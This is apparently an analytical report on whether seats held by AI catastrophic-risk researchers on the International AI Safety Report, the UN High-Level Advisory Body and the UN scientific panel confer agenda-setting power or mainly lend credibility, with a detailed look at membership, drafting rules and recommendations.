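# Expert panel seats on the International AI Safety Report and UN advisory bodies

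## What a seat on an expert panel can give its holder

Since 2023, governments and the United Nations have set up three international bodies of experts on artificial intelligence (AI), and people known for warning that AI could cause a catastrophe have held seats on all three. One of them, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the International AI Safety Report (the Safety Report), a research review that the UK government commissioned when it hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The 40 members of the new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN scientific panel) elected him co-chair on 3 March 2026, alongside the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

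A seat on one of these panels might let its holder influence what governments discuss, or it might do little more than add a respected name to a document that a committee wrote.

"Catastrophic-risk researcher" here means someone whose published work or public position treats very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI as a leading concern. Bengio fits this description, as do Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both senior advisers to the Safety Report's second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of research on existential risk, also fits it. He sat on the UN's High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the UN advisory body).

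| Body | Creator and date | Members | Best-known catastrophic-risk researchers | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN advisory body | UN Secretary-General, 2023 | 39 | Jaan Tallinn (member) | Policy advice, ending with *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) |
| Safety Report | UK government, November 2023 | No fixed membership; over 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition | Yoshua Bengio (chair); Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell (senior advisers) | Scientific assessments: interim version in May 2024, full editions in January 2025 and February 2026 |
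| UN scientific panel | UN General Assembly, August 2025; members appointed February 2026 | 40 | Yoshua Bengio (co-chair) | Annual scientific assessments; preliminary report in July 2026 |

A scientific assessment reviews existing research for governments and describes the evidence without recommending policy. The UN advisory body was free to recommend policy, and its final report proposed creating the UN scientific panel. Members of the other two bodies cannot recommend policy, so if their seats carry any power, it must come from choosing which subjects to cover and how to describe them.

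### Agenda power

Agenda power is the ability to decide which questions decision-makers take up, and in what terms. The idea goes back to a dispute over who ran American towns. Sociologists kept finding that a few people did, while political scientists kept finding that power was widely spread. *Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that both had missed a form of power, which *Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) called "nondecision-making", the practice of confining decisions to "safe" issues by influencing a community's values, institutions and procedures. Researchers who study only open decisions overlook it, because a subject that never comes up produces no vote to study.

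Expert panels are also subject to nondecisions, which keep issues off the agenda. The UN scientific panel's mandate covers AI only "in the non-military domain", so even a co-chair who is alarmed about autonomous weapons cannot make them a subject of its annual report. Governments set this limit before the panel had any members.

Most of what a panel seat confers would not count as power under the stricter definition in Bachrach and Baratz's 1963 paper. They required a conflict between two parties, compliance by one of them, and a threatened sanction as the reason for complying. Without a sanction they called it influence, and an expert has very little to threaten a government with. "Agenda power" is therefore a looser term than theirs, but two of their warnings still apply. The first is against mistaking the apparent instruments of power for power itself, as they suspected the United States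 had done when it armed Chiang Kai-shek's side in the Chinese civil war. The second concerns the "rule of anticipated reactions". A president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass will have a good record of getting bills passed but no power over Congress. Similarly, a chair whose every draft survives review may have asked only for what the reviewers would accept.

Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that "nondecision" had never become a useful analytic tool, partly because it fails to separate covert control from the general bias of a political system. The objection seems fair, and it matters for the cases. A panel's finished document looks the same whether the chair kept a subject out or nobody in the field thought of it, so an omission is evidence about a seat-holder only when some record connects it to that person.

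In a widely used definition from *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon described the agenda as the subjects to which officials, and people close to them, pay serious attention at a given time. A problem can be on the agenda and remain unsolved. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that Kingdon pictured three separate streams: attention to a problem, the production of solutions, and policymakers' willingness to choose one. Policy changes when the streams meet during a "window of opportunity". Because attention soon shifts, someone must usually have prepared the solution beforehand. On this account, a panel's document could go unread for two years and then matter a great deal after an accident. But in Kingdon's study of American federal policy, academics had more effect on the alternatives officials considered than on the agenda, which elected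 politicians did more to set.

### Credibility lending

Credibility lending is the opposite possibility, where a panel member's reputation makes a document more widely believed without changing what it says. The theory behind it comes from the political scientist Christina Boswell. *The Political Functions of Expert Knowledge* (Boswell, 2008) describes three reasons bureaucracies want expert knowledge. The first is to make better decisions, which is its instrumental function. The other two are symbolic. An organisation seen consulting experts strengthens its claim to money or jurisdiction (legitimising), and an organisation in a policy fight can use research to support the position it already holds (substantiating).

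Boswell expects an organisation's mix of uses for expert knowledge to depend on how outsiders judge it. If they judge it by results, it has reason to use knowledge instrumentally, to inform its decisions. If they judge it by its statements and decisions, being seen to consult experts matters more. Each use should also leave different traces. Officials who want knowledge for decisions help select the topics, follow the findings closely and have no particular reason to publicise them. Officials who want legitimacy are less involved in the research but publicise it widely. Those who want evidence to support their case publicise whatever suits it.

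Boswell studied the European Commission's work on immigration, particularly a research body called the European Migration Network. She chose a case where symbolic use was especially likely and called it a first "plausibility probe", so it shows that such use can happen but not how common it is. Still, the UN looks much like the kind of organisation she had in mind. The UN scientific panel presents its findings to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting of governments that has no regulatory or enforcement role, so outsiders can hardly judge it by the rules it enforces. Boswell's theory would predict a lot of legitimising use there, with much publicity for Turing and Nobel laureates. Such publicity is easy to find, but it is weak evidence, because a panel that exists to inform every government would publicise its work anyway.

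### The case that experts do set agendas

Peter Haas, a scholar of international relations, made the best-developed theoretical case on the other side. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of a journal issue on the subject, describes "epistemic communities", networks of professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project. Governments facing a problem such as a thinning ozone layer may not know what their own interests are, so they ask specialists, whose description of the problem suggests what is at stake and which remedies make sense. If members of the network then take posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view of the problem can outlast the initial uncertainty. Contributors to the journal issue found that such communities had framed the debate on nuclear arms control,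 whaling, the ozone layer and trade in services, and so affected later negotiations.

AI fits the first condition well, since few technical subjects leave ministers more uncertain. But two limits that Haas identified apply directly to AI panels. How far states follow an expert network still depends on the distribution of power among states, and when evidence is ambiguous and experts split into factions, politics tends to settle the matter. AI researchers are split this way over catastrophic risk, and so are the panels. The Safety Report's senior advisers include both Hinton and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist well known for scepticism about catastrophic forecasts. Catastrophic-risk researchers may form an epistemic community in Haas's sense, but the panels they sit on do not, so a member who wants the text to reflect that community's view must get it accepted by colleagues who hold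 a different one.

### The climate panel as the yardstick

People measure all three AI bodies against the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), founded in 1988. Governments control the start and end of the IPCC's work. According to De Pryck's *Governmental Approval*, member governments decide whether to produce a report and approve its outline, which consists of chapter titles and short indicative points. Scientists then draft the chapters on their own. The IPCC sends the first draft to expert reviewers, then sends the second draft and a draft Summary for Policymakers to both experts and governments (IPCC, 2024). After governments send another round of written comments, their delegates spend about a week approving the summary line by line, while the report's authors sit on a podium and answer objections. If delegates cannot agree, the session's chair moves them to a side meeting.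 If that fails too, they can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or agree to delete the passage. Governments do not debate the wording of the long chapters, but "accept" them by acknowledging that they are comprehensive, objective and balanced (IPCC, 2024).

This procedure gives governments far more control than they have over most expert documents, but the authors still have some power. De Pryck retells a story from the philosopher John Broome, an IPCC author. Delegates came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice from the IPCC's 2014 synthesis report. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became noticeably more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. The authors were able to keep their paragraph because the governments needed their names on the document. Credibility lending can therefore give experts some agenda power. When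 a document depends on an expert's reputation, the expert can threaten to withdraw their name, which is about as close as a panel member comes to holding a sanction in Bachrach and Baratz's sense.

Approval also binds governments less than its defenders hope. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, then formally stated that it was not endorsing the findings. At the UN climate conference later that year, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a text that would have "welcomed" the report.

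*Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), an announcement from Mila, the research institute Bengio founded, presents the Safety Report as inspired by the IPCC. Unlike the IPCC, the Safety Report does not require line-by-line government approval, and government nominees only comment on its drafts. The UN scientific panel's findings also need no sign-off from the UN. Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that heavy government involvement damages scientific credibility, while complete isolation from governments can make findings irrelevant to policy. Without line-by-line approval, a seat-holder probably has more room to shape the text than an IPCC author does, but less assurance that any government will feel bound by it.

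### Four questions for the cases

The theories differ on points that one can partly check: whether the seat-holder chose the questions, whether they changed the text, and whether governments adopted the text's terms and acted on them.

Mandates, outlines and scoping notes record how a panel chose its questions. Their dates show whether a subject was already on the agenda when a seat-holder joined. The best evidence of the seat-holder's influence would be a proposal of theirs that others at first resisted. Even a clear change of scope can be hard to attribute to anyone in particular. The Safety Report's 2026 edition narrowed its focus to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, which the 2025 edition had covered. In his foreword, Bengio attributes the change to "extensive consultation". But Bengio and colleagues also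 point to the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which governments had already singled out risks at the frontier.

Whether the seat changed the text is harder to judge, because it means guessing what the body would have written with someone else in the seat. Successive drafts, recorded dissents and members' accounts of what they fought over all help. A passage that matches the seat-holder's published views is some evidence of influence if colleagues disagreed on the point, but very little if everyone agreed.

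Adopted terms appear in declarations, laws and official speeches. The most useful phrases for tracing influence are those distinctive to one document, such as the Safety Report's "evidence dilemma", in which governments must act on AI before the evidence is clear or wait until it may be too late. If such a phrase was absent from government texts before publication and spreads through them afterward, the document is a plausible source. The Haas volume goes further by comparing policymakers' beliefs in one country over time, and by comparing countries where an expert community was active with countries where none was.

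Action means a law, a budget, an institution or an agreement that would probably not exist in the same form otherwise. It needs a separate question because ideas often reach the agenda and go no further, a puzzle that *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) sets out to explain. Still, *Comparative Studies of Policy Agendas* (Baumgartner, Green-Pedersen and Jones, 2006) reports that rising government attention to an issue signals that serious policy change is likely, contrary to an older view that elites give attention to issues they don't intend to act on. Evidence that governments adopted a panel's terms should therefore raise one's estimate that they will act, but it doesn't show that they have acted, and the attention may have had a cause other than the panel.

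Counting appointments doesn't answer any of the four questions. A count shows only who was invited, and people are invited for different reasons. The UN chose the members of its scientific panel for expertise, but also for balance across regions, between men and women, and between developed and developing countries. Causation may also run in reverse, since a government already worried about catastrophic risk is more likely to invite people who warn of it. A count also gives every seat equal weight, although a chair with ultimate responsibility for a document holds a very different position from one member among 39.

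## The UN High-Level Advisory Body: one catastrophic-risk seat among thirty-nine

UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced the members of the advisory body on 26 October 2023, less than a week before the Bletchley Park summit. He had first proposed such a body in 2020. At the press conference he set aside "doomsday scenarios" and warned that malicious uses of AI could weaken trust in institutions and threaten democracy. The body would have little power of its own, Henshall (2023) observed in *What the U.N.'s AI Advisory Group Will Do*, but its advice could determine the form of a future UN agency for AI.

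The body's terms of reference appear in an annex to its final report, the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024). Members had to deliver a first report by the end of 2023 on options for governing AI internationally. A second report, due by 31 August 2024, could recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new agency. Members served for a year in a personal capacity and had to respect "national, regional, and industry prerogatives". Whether the world needs an AI inspectorate, probably the most important question for a catastrophic-risk researcher, was therefore on the agenda before any members joined.

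The UN's original call, *High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, was for up to 32 experts. It drew more than 1,800 nominees from 128 countries, according to the UN's draft slides on the body's work, *Governing AI for Humanity*. A senior UN official told reporters that the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, had picked the group with input from other UN organisations. Gill then became a member. His office housed the secretariat and later ran the body's survey of experts, which gave him much more opportunity than an ordinary member to influence what the group discussed.

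### Who held the seats

The table sorts the 39 people named in the United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) by main post and by the regional group of their listed country.

| Main post, October 2023 | Members | UN regional group | Members |
|---|---|---|---|
| University or research institute | 15 | Western Europe and others | 14 |
| Government, parliament or court | 9 | Asia and the Pacific | 11 |
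| Company | 6 | Africa | 6 |
| Non-profit organisation | 6 | Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
| Other | 3 | Eastern Europe | 3 |
| | | No country given | 1 |

Some of the sorting is a judgement call. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, who sat in the Saudi parliament and also taught computer science, counts here under government. "Other" covers an executive of an Israeli health-care provider, a digital anthropologist and Gill. "Western Europe and others" is the UN's label for a group that includes the United States, Israel and New Zealand. The regional count makes the body look less American than it was because the UN listed people by nationality. James Manyika of Google appears under Zimbabwe and Mira Murati of OpenAI under Albania.

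Jaan Tallinn is one of the six people from non-profits. The UN introduced him as co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. According to his entry in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, he also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and gives money to organisations working on existential and catastrophic risks. He had previously sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI. The World Economic Forum's profile, *Jaan Tallinn*, describes him as an early investor in DeepMind and Anthropic. He is an engineer and philanthropist by trade, but counts as a catastrophic-risk researcher because of his public positions.

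Yi Zeng is harder to classify. He directs a laboratory for brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and is the founding director of the Center for Long-term AI. His UN biography lists AI safety among his interests, along with ethics, governance and sustainable development, and mentions networks he leads on development and on military AI. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. This is some evidence for counting him, but Manyika signed it too, and few people would call a Google senior vice president a catastrophic-risk researcher on that basis. Signing shows that someone takes the risk seriously, but not that it is one of their main concerns. Zeng's work on long-term AI makes him a stronger candidate than Manyika, and counting him would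 bring the total to two catastrophic-risk seats among the 39.

Counting him makes little difference to the distribution of authority, because neither Tallinn nor Zeng was a co-chair or co-rapporteur. The co-chairs were Manyika and Carme Artigas, then Spain's secretary of state for AI. The co-rapporteurs were Ian Bremmer, who runs a political-risk consultancy, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Some colleagues were also wary of catastrophic risk as a subject. On her appointment, Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, said in a press release from ALLAI (2023), a Dutch organisation she co-founded, that she wanted a balanced debate "without fear mongering or extreme down-playing". In the same release, her co-founder praised her as someone "averse to unfounded visions of the future".

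### What the reports say about catastrophe

The body published its interim report on 21 December 2023. The report centred on seven functions that international governance of AI should perform, including "horizon scanning for risks", according to the UN press release *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023). The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre that worked on the long-term future, criticised the report in its *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*. The institute complained that the report gave little direct attention to existential risk, "conspicuously" left out any explicit reference to it in several places, and alluded to the precautionary principle without acknowledging that it applies to existential risk. It argued that concern about extinction or the collapse of civilisation was by then a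 mainstream position among leading AI companies, international leaders and experts.

The final report came out on 19 September 2024 and covers catastrophe only briefly. In describing the views they heard during consultations, the members mention people who fear division, unemployment "and even extinction", with a footnote to the Center for AI Safety's statement. They say they do not know whether a utopian or a dystopian future is more likely, and that they have concentrated on near-term opportunities and risks, "based on science and grounded in fact". That last phrase explains their choice, but it is a little unfair to people who look further ahead, since a forecast about 2035 can also draw on evidence.

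The way the members classified risks pushed in the same direction. They called it "a fool's errand" to compile a complete list of AI risks, and proposed asking who is vulnerable instead of what might go wrong. Their scheme has four headings:

- individuals (dignity, safety, jobs, civil liberties)
- politics and society (discrimination, security, elections, trust)
- the economy (concentrated power, technological dependency, financial stability)
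- the environment (use of energy, water and minerals)

Sorting harms by victim is useful because a question about children or migrants leads quickly to a ministry that can act, while "risk to safety" may lead nowhere. But extinction threatens everybody, so the scheme has no obvious heading for it. Loss of control over AI systems isn't an entry either. The nearest entries are "loss of human autonomy", in a list that runs from manipulation to AI-assisted targeting, and a mention of AI's interaction with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear systems. An earlier version of the scheme appeared in the interim report, so the critics had a chance to object, and the members kept it.

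The consultations show a similar pattern. The members held "deep dives", meetings with outside experts, on subjects including agriculture, children, faith, gender, health, the future of work and standards. Three dealt with peace and security. None had catastrophic risk or loss of control as its declared subject, although participants may well have raised both.

### The survey of experts

The body asked Gill's office to survey experts, and 348 from 68 countries responded between 13 and 25 May 2024. The office built the invitation list from its own contacts and those of the body's members, then added people from under-represented regions. Of the respondents, 175 were nationals of Western group countries and 173 were not. They used a five-point scale to rate their concern that harms in each of 14 areas would become "substantially more serious and/or widespread" within 18 months.

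Respondents were most often worried about damage to the integrity of information, with 78 per cent concerned or very concerned. The use of AI in war by states followed at 75 per cent, inequality from concentrated ownership of AI at 74 per cent, and malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups at 72 per cent. The two areas closest to what catastrophic-risk researchers write about ranked lowest and were the only ones that concerned fewer than half of the respondents. Unintended autonomous actions by AI systems, which the questionnaire illustrated with "loss of human control over autonomous agents", concerned 42 per cent, and unintended interactions among several AI systems concerned 38 per cent.

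These survey results don't show that the experts dismissed catastrophic risk. The 18-month window ended in November 2025, so someone who thought there was a one-in-ten chance of disaster by 2035 could have ticked "not concerned". No question dealt with extinction or catastrophic harm, and the ratings of concern didn't separate how likely a harm was from how bad it would be. The answers do show that in May 2024 most of these experts did not expect loss of control to become much more pressing in the near future. Even so, one in six of those who were very concerned about unintended harms named AI agents as a trend likely to have some of the most surprising or significant effects on risk.

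Respondents from outside the Western group rated unintended autonomous actions as more worrying (an average of 3.28 out of 5) than Western respondents did (2.95), which was among the widest gaps between the two groups. This is surprising because people often describe the fear of losing control of AI as a preoccupation of rich Western countries. The members concluded from the regional differences that defining shared risks requires contributors from everywhere.

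The choice of an 18-month window mattered at least as much as the answers, because it kept long-range risks off the agenda without anyone having to argue that they were unimportant. This is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by a nondecision. There is no public record of who chose the window or whether Tallinn objected. Debnam's complaint about the concept applies here too, because the window may have been a deliberate attempt to narrow the agenda or may merely reflect the habits of people who design surveys about the near future.

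### Seven recommendations and no agency

The body's final recommendations were for the UN to create:

1. an independent international scientific panel on AI
2. a twice-yearly policy dialogue on AI governance
3. an exchange for AI standards
4. a network of centres to build countries' capacity in AI
5. a global fund for AI, to help countries that lack computing power, data and training
6. a global framework for AI training data
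7. a small AI office in the UN Secretariat

Only the panel, the dialogue and the standards exchange have much to do with risk, and all three would collect or share information. None of the seven proposals would let anyone inspect an AI company or stop it from training a model.

The members considered an agency with powers of "reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement", but wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one and that governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. They also doubted the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Nuclear weapons are costly to build, hard to hide and dependent on specific materials that governments largely control, whereas AI is a loose collection of technologies, much of it in private hands. The members expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor difficult to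 conceal.

But the advisory body's members left open the option of an agency, in language much like a catastrophic-risk researcher's. They suggested that governments might reconsider one if there were a prospect of "uncontrollable or uncontainable AI systems", or signs of "superintelligence", which they did not see in the AI of 2024. They cited the 1975 limits on gene-splicing research as a precedent, and the continuing restrictions on human cloning as the sort of red line that AI research might one day need. In a footnote, they named a ban on developing uncontrollable systems as something a future UN forum could debate. They also warned that, given the speed and opacity of AI, waiting for a threat to appear could mean responding too late. The first full edition of the Safety Report made much the same point four months later, under the name "evidence dilemma". The advisory body proposed a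 "watching brief", in which experts would watch for emerging threats and member states would decide whether to begin anything formal.

By contrast, the members urged governments to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026 and wanted a clear red line against relying on AI to select and engage targets. At the time, 120 countries already supported a treaty, and the Secretary-General had called for one. The members seem to have been willing to ask for prohibitions that many states already supported.

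### What the advocates had asked for

Catastrophic-risk advocates wanted much more. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, which Tallinn signed, asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The Global Priorities Institute told the advisory body that global governance measures might be needed soon. Measured against those requests, the final report is a clear disappointment. It proposes neither a pause nor an inspectorate, and it defers a decision on either until the danger is easier to see.

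It is unclear how Tallinn felt about this, since he doesn't seem to have published an account of the work and the document offers little evidence of his view. The members presented it as a "majority consensus" that no individual was expected to endorse in full, and it contains no signed dissents. Members could still include a minority concern, as in a passage that attributes to "some Advisory Body members" the view that personalised AI may be a turning point for human beings. The passages on extinction and uncontrollable AI have no such attribution.

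Those passages are the most likely to reflect Tallinn's influence. The Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn* lists him as a board member of the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the statement in the extinction footnote. But Zeng and Manyika had signed that statement, so three members, including a co-chair, had a link to it. The body had also received more than 250 outside written submissions, and in February 2024 it held a consultation with Mila, Bengio's institute in Montreal. Any of these could account for the footnote and the paragraphs on thresholds. The terms of reference also required the members to consider an agency, and it's hard to discuss when the world would need one without describing AI that has got out of control. Tallinn's contribution to these passages could therefore have been large or very small.

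The evidence for credibility lending is also thin. When the UN launched the final report, it described the members in *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024) as the "most representative expert group" of their kind. That claim rests on the group's breadth rather than any single member's reputation. Tallinn's presence did help to make it true, because a body without anyone from the catastrophic-risk community could have been accused of hearing only one side. In Boswell's terms, this is a weak legitimising use of expertise, and someone else from the same community would have served nearly as well.

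### From recommendation to resolution

The body's clearest lasting effect is the scientific panel. The members proposed a panel of 30 to 50 experts, serving in a personal capacity for an initial period of three to five years. It would publish an annual survey of AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also publish quarterly digests on how AI could help with the UN's development goals, and extra reports when new risks emerged. The members suggested it build on other work, including the interim version of the Safety Report.

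Governments took up the idea at once. On 22 September 2024, world leaders adopted by consensus the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation that committed them to creating a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance. The General Assembly set up both on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. Minkara (2026), writing for the UN's information centre in Washington, calls the panel the "direct product" of the advisory body's recommendation. The panel's size, three-year terms and annual report all fit what the members had proposed, which supports her account. However, the governments left out military AI, the subject on which the advisory body had been boldest.

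The final report came out three days before leaders adopted the Compact, and diplomats had been negotiating that text for months, so they can't have taken the idea from the finished document. They probably heard it in the body's briefings, which ran from January 2024, and the influence may have gone both ways. The members wrote that in designing the UN's role they had kept in mind "what could realistically be achieved within a year". This is an example of the rule of anticipated reactions, in which people shape their proposals around what they expect others to accept, and it makes the body's success weaker evidence of power than it looks.

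As far as anyone can tell, the catastrophic-risk seat had very little influence on the recommendation for a panel. An "IPCC-like model" was already among the options for the body to examine when ALLAI announced Dignum's appointment, days before the first meeting. The members also justified the panel on grounds unrelated to catastrophe, arguing that policymakers struggled to tell hype from reality, that companies knew far more than governments did, and that research was becoming increasingly private. Those arguments appeal to a minister in Nairobi or a digital-rights lawyer in Lahore at least as much as to Tallinn. Catastrophic-risk researchers had their own reason to want a panel, since the members suggested that it could commission research on the thresholds for an agency. Tallinn was therefore probably in favour, but so was nearly everyone else, and the recommendation would almost certainly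 have survived without him.

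## How the International AI Safety Report is written and who decides what it says

Yoshua Bengio has far more formal authority over the Safety Report than Jaan Tallinn had on the UN advisory body. Under the report's published rules, the chair decides its scope, appoints its writers and has the final say on its wording. Whether this lets him set the agenda depends a good deal on what governments had already decided when he took the job.

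### The commission and the editions

In late October 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, proposed a global expert panel to report on the state of AI science. On 2 November, the second day of the Bletchley Park summit, he announced that the governments present had agreed and would each nominate experts. He introduced Bengio as the chair (Sunak, 2023, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*).

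Official accounts differ slightly on who chose Bengio. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement Britain issued as chair of the summit, says that "the UK has commissioned" him and that the other countries agreed to support the report. In a press release the same day, the UK government (2023) wrote that countries had agreed he would lead it. Britain probably picked him and the others accepted the choice. Neither the speech nor the summit statement mentions an open call or another candidate, whereas the UN had invited nominations for its advisory body.

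The British government already knew Bengio well. In September 2023 the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), a team in the UK's science department that studied risks from the most advanced AI, named him to its advisory board. Other members included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on aligning AI with human intentions, and the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. The taskforce was also working with the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction Bengio had signed that May. The government was therefore already worried about catastrophic risk when it commissioned Bengio, who shared that worry. His chairmanship probably didn't bring the subject to British ministers' attention, although he may have helped do so earlier as an adviser.

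The team has since published three main editions and two shorter updates.

| Edition | Date | Experts | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report | May 2024 | 75 | Capabilities, risks and technical safeguards of general-purpose AI |
| First full report | January 2025 | 96 | The same, at greater length |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | | New capabilities and what they imply for risk |
| Second Key Update | November 2025 | | Safeguards and risk management |
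| Second full report | February 2026 | Over 100 | "Emerging risks" from general-purpose AI |

The main editions each came out shortly before an international AI summit, in Seoul, Paris and then India. Updates came out between the second and third editions because AI was moving "far too fast for a single annual report", as the writers argued in a piece quoted in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). The first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), credits 23 senior advisers, all of whom stayed on for the 2026 edition. In the second update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio (2025) reported progress in training safer models and monitoring their outputs, but wrote that it was often uncertain how well these measures prevented harm.

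Bengio's position has no fixed term. When the first full report came out, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) announced that he would stay as chair for 2025 and that Britain would provide the secretariat until governments agreed on a long-term international home. A year later, he was still chair and the secretariat was still largely British.

### From draft to print

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short document of 33 numbered points. Tracing one sentence from the 2026 summary, about AI systems escaping human control, shows how they work: "Current systems lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

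Loss of control had to be within the report's scope before anyone could write about it. The chair decides the scope after taking advice from the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members are nominated by governments and international organisations. He also appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The secretariat handles recruitment and can suggest names, but the chair makes the final decision on who writes.

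The writers produce a draft. As Bengio and colleagues describe the 2026 process, outside specialists comment on early versions of each section. The whole draft then goes to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, companies and civil society organisations. The writers and chair consider the comments and adopt them "where appropriate".

A panel member who thinks a sentence is too reassuring can object at a panel meeting. The panel meets at least twice for each report, with Bengio presiding, and the secretariat gathers members' comments and coordinates the edits. Bengio and the secretariat must first look for wording that the whole panel can accept, but if they fail, Bengio decides. Panel members then see a near-final version, and anyone who still disagrees can ask for the objection to be noted in a footnote or an appendix. They can't block the sentence, whereas a determined delegation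 at the IPCC can hold one up or get it deleted.

Descriptions of the panel's role have narrowed over time. At its launch in February 2024, Bengio promised in the UK government's *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report* that countries would "all have a hand in its writing". That May, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) thanked the panel for shaping the scope at the outset and commenting on the full draft. The 2026 edition says the panel gave "technical feedback only". This wording protects the writers' independence, and perhaps also the governments, since a country whose nominee gave only technical feedback has not endorsed the report.

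According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a membership list updated in July 2025, panel members also "will share and promote the findings" at home. Several are well placed to do so. France nominated its national coordinator for AI, and Canada nominated its chief science adviser. Yi Zeng represents China and Amandeep Singh Gill represents the UN; both sat on the UN advisory body. The July 2025 list includes a US nominee, a lawyer from the Commerce Department, but the 2026 edition does not include the United States among the nominating countries.

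The secretariat has less formal authority than the panel but probably more influence on the wording. In 2026 it had 14 named staff, nine at the UK AI Security Institute and five at Mila. They recruit writers, sort the panel's objections and turn them into edits, and advise the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. Neither host is disinterested, since the institute is a government body concerned with frontier AI risks and Bengio founded Mila.

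It is somewhat unclear who has final authority over the report. The rules give it to the chair, Bengio, alone, but each edition credits "full discretion" to the independent experts as a group, under his leadership. These descriptions conflict only if Bengio and the writers disagree, and there is no public record of that happening. The rules formally applied only to the interim and January 2025 reports and called for a review before any later one, but the process that Bengio and colleagues describe for 2026 looks much the same.

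People also disagree about who wrote the rules. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment and an Oxford research group, says Britain set them "unilaterally" and gave the chair "full editorial control". The UK government describes them as "agreed by the Chair and Expert Advisory Panel". Britain published the rules on the day it announced the panel, which suggests that members mostly accepted an existing text rather than negotiating it. The Carnegie paper's account also deserves some weight because its authors knew the process. Claire Dennis, one of its two lead authors, was listed in the secretariat by January 2025, and Kwan Yee Ng, another author, has helped write all three main editions.

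The clearest published use of the chair's discretion is a two-page note in the January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. After the writers finished on 5 December 2024, OpenAI released results showing that a model called o3 beat earlier systems on hard tests of programming and reasoning. In the note, Bengio (2025) warned that the trends behind these results could have "profound implications for AI risks" and said people should read the report's risk assessments with them in mind. He also wrote that there was no evidence yet of o3's effects in the real world. Few other contributors could have added such a note after the writing was finished.

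Only one panel member has used the appendix to dissent. In the interim report, Ciarán Seoighe, nominated by Ireland, wrote that the tone was "excessively negative" and might lead policymakers to conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted future editions to assess AI's effects on education, democracy and the information people rely on, and called the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission.

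The first complaint may have had some effect. The January 2025 edition opens with a new passage on AI's benefits, including the remark that AI makes people and organisations more effective in most applications. The second complaint had less effect, since neither later edition has a section on human rights assessments. Neither has an appendix of differing views, which could mean that the panel was satisfied, or that members had learned to settle for whatever edits they could get earlier.

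### Who wrote the 2026 edition

The 2026 edition lists 33 writers at four levels of seniority. According to their listed affiliations, 18 work at universities or research institutes, 12 at non-profits and think tanks, one at a British government research agency, and none at an AI company. The other two are independent.

The next table counts people from catastrophic-risk organisations and known critics of concerns about AI catastrophe. An organisation qualifies if very large or irreversible harm from advanced AI is a central reason for its work. This definition covers SaferAI, the KIRA Center, Forethought, Apollo Research, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, and LawZero, which Bengio founded in 2025 to develop safer AI. A known critic is someone who has argued publicly that fears of AI catastrophe are exaggerated or distract from more pressing harms.

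| Role in 2026 | People | At a catastrophic-risk organisation | Known critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lead writers | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapter leads | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Core writers | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Writing group | 24 | 4 | 1 |
| Advisers to the chair | 2 | 1 | 0 |
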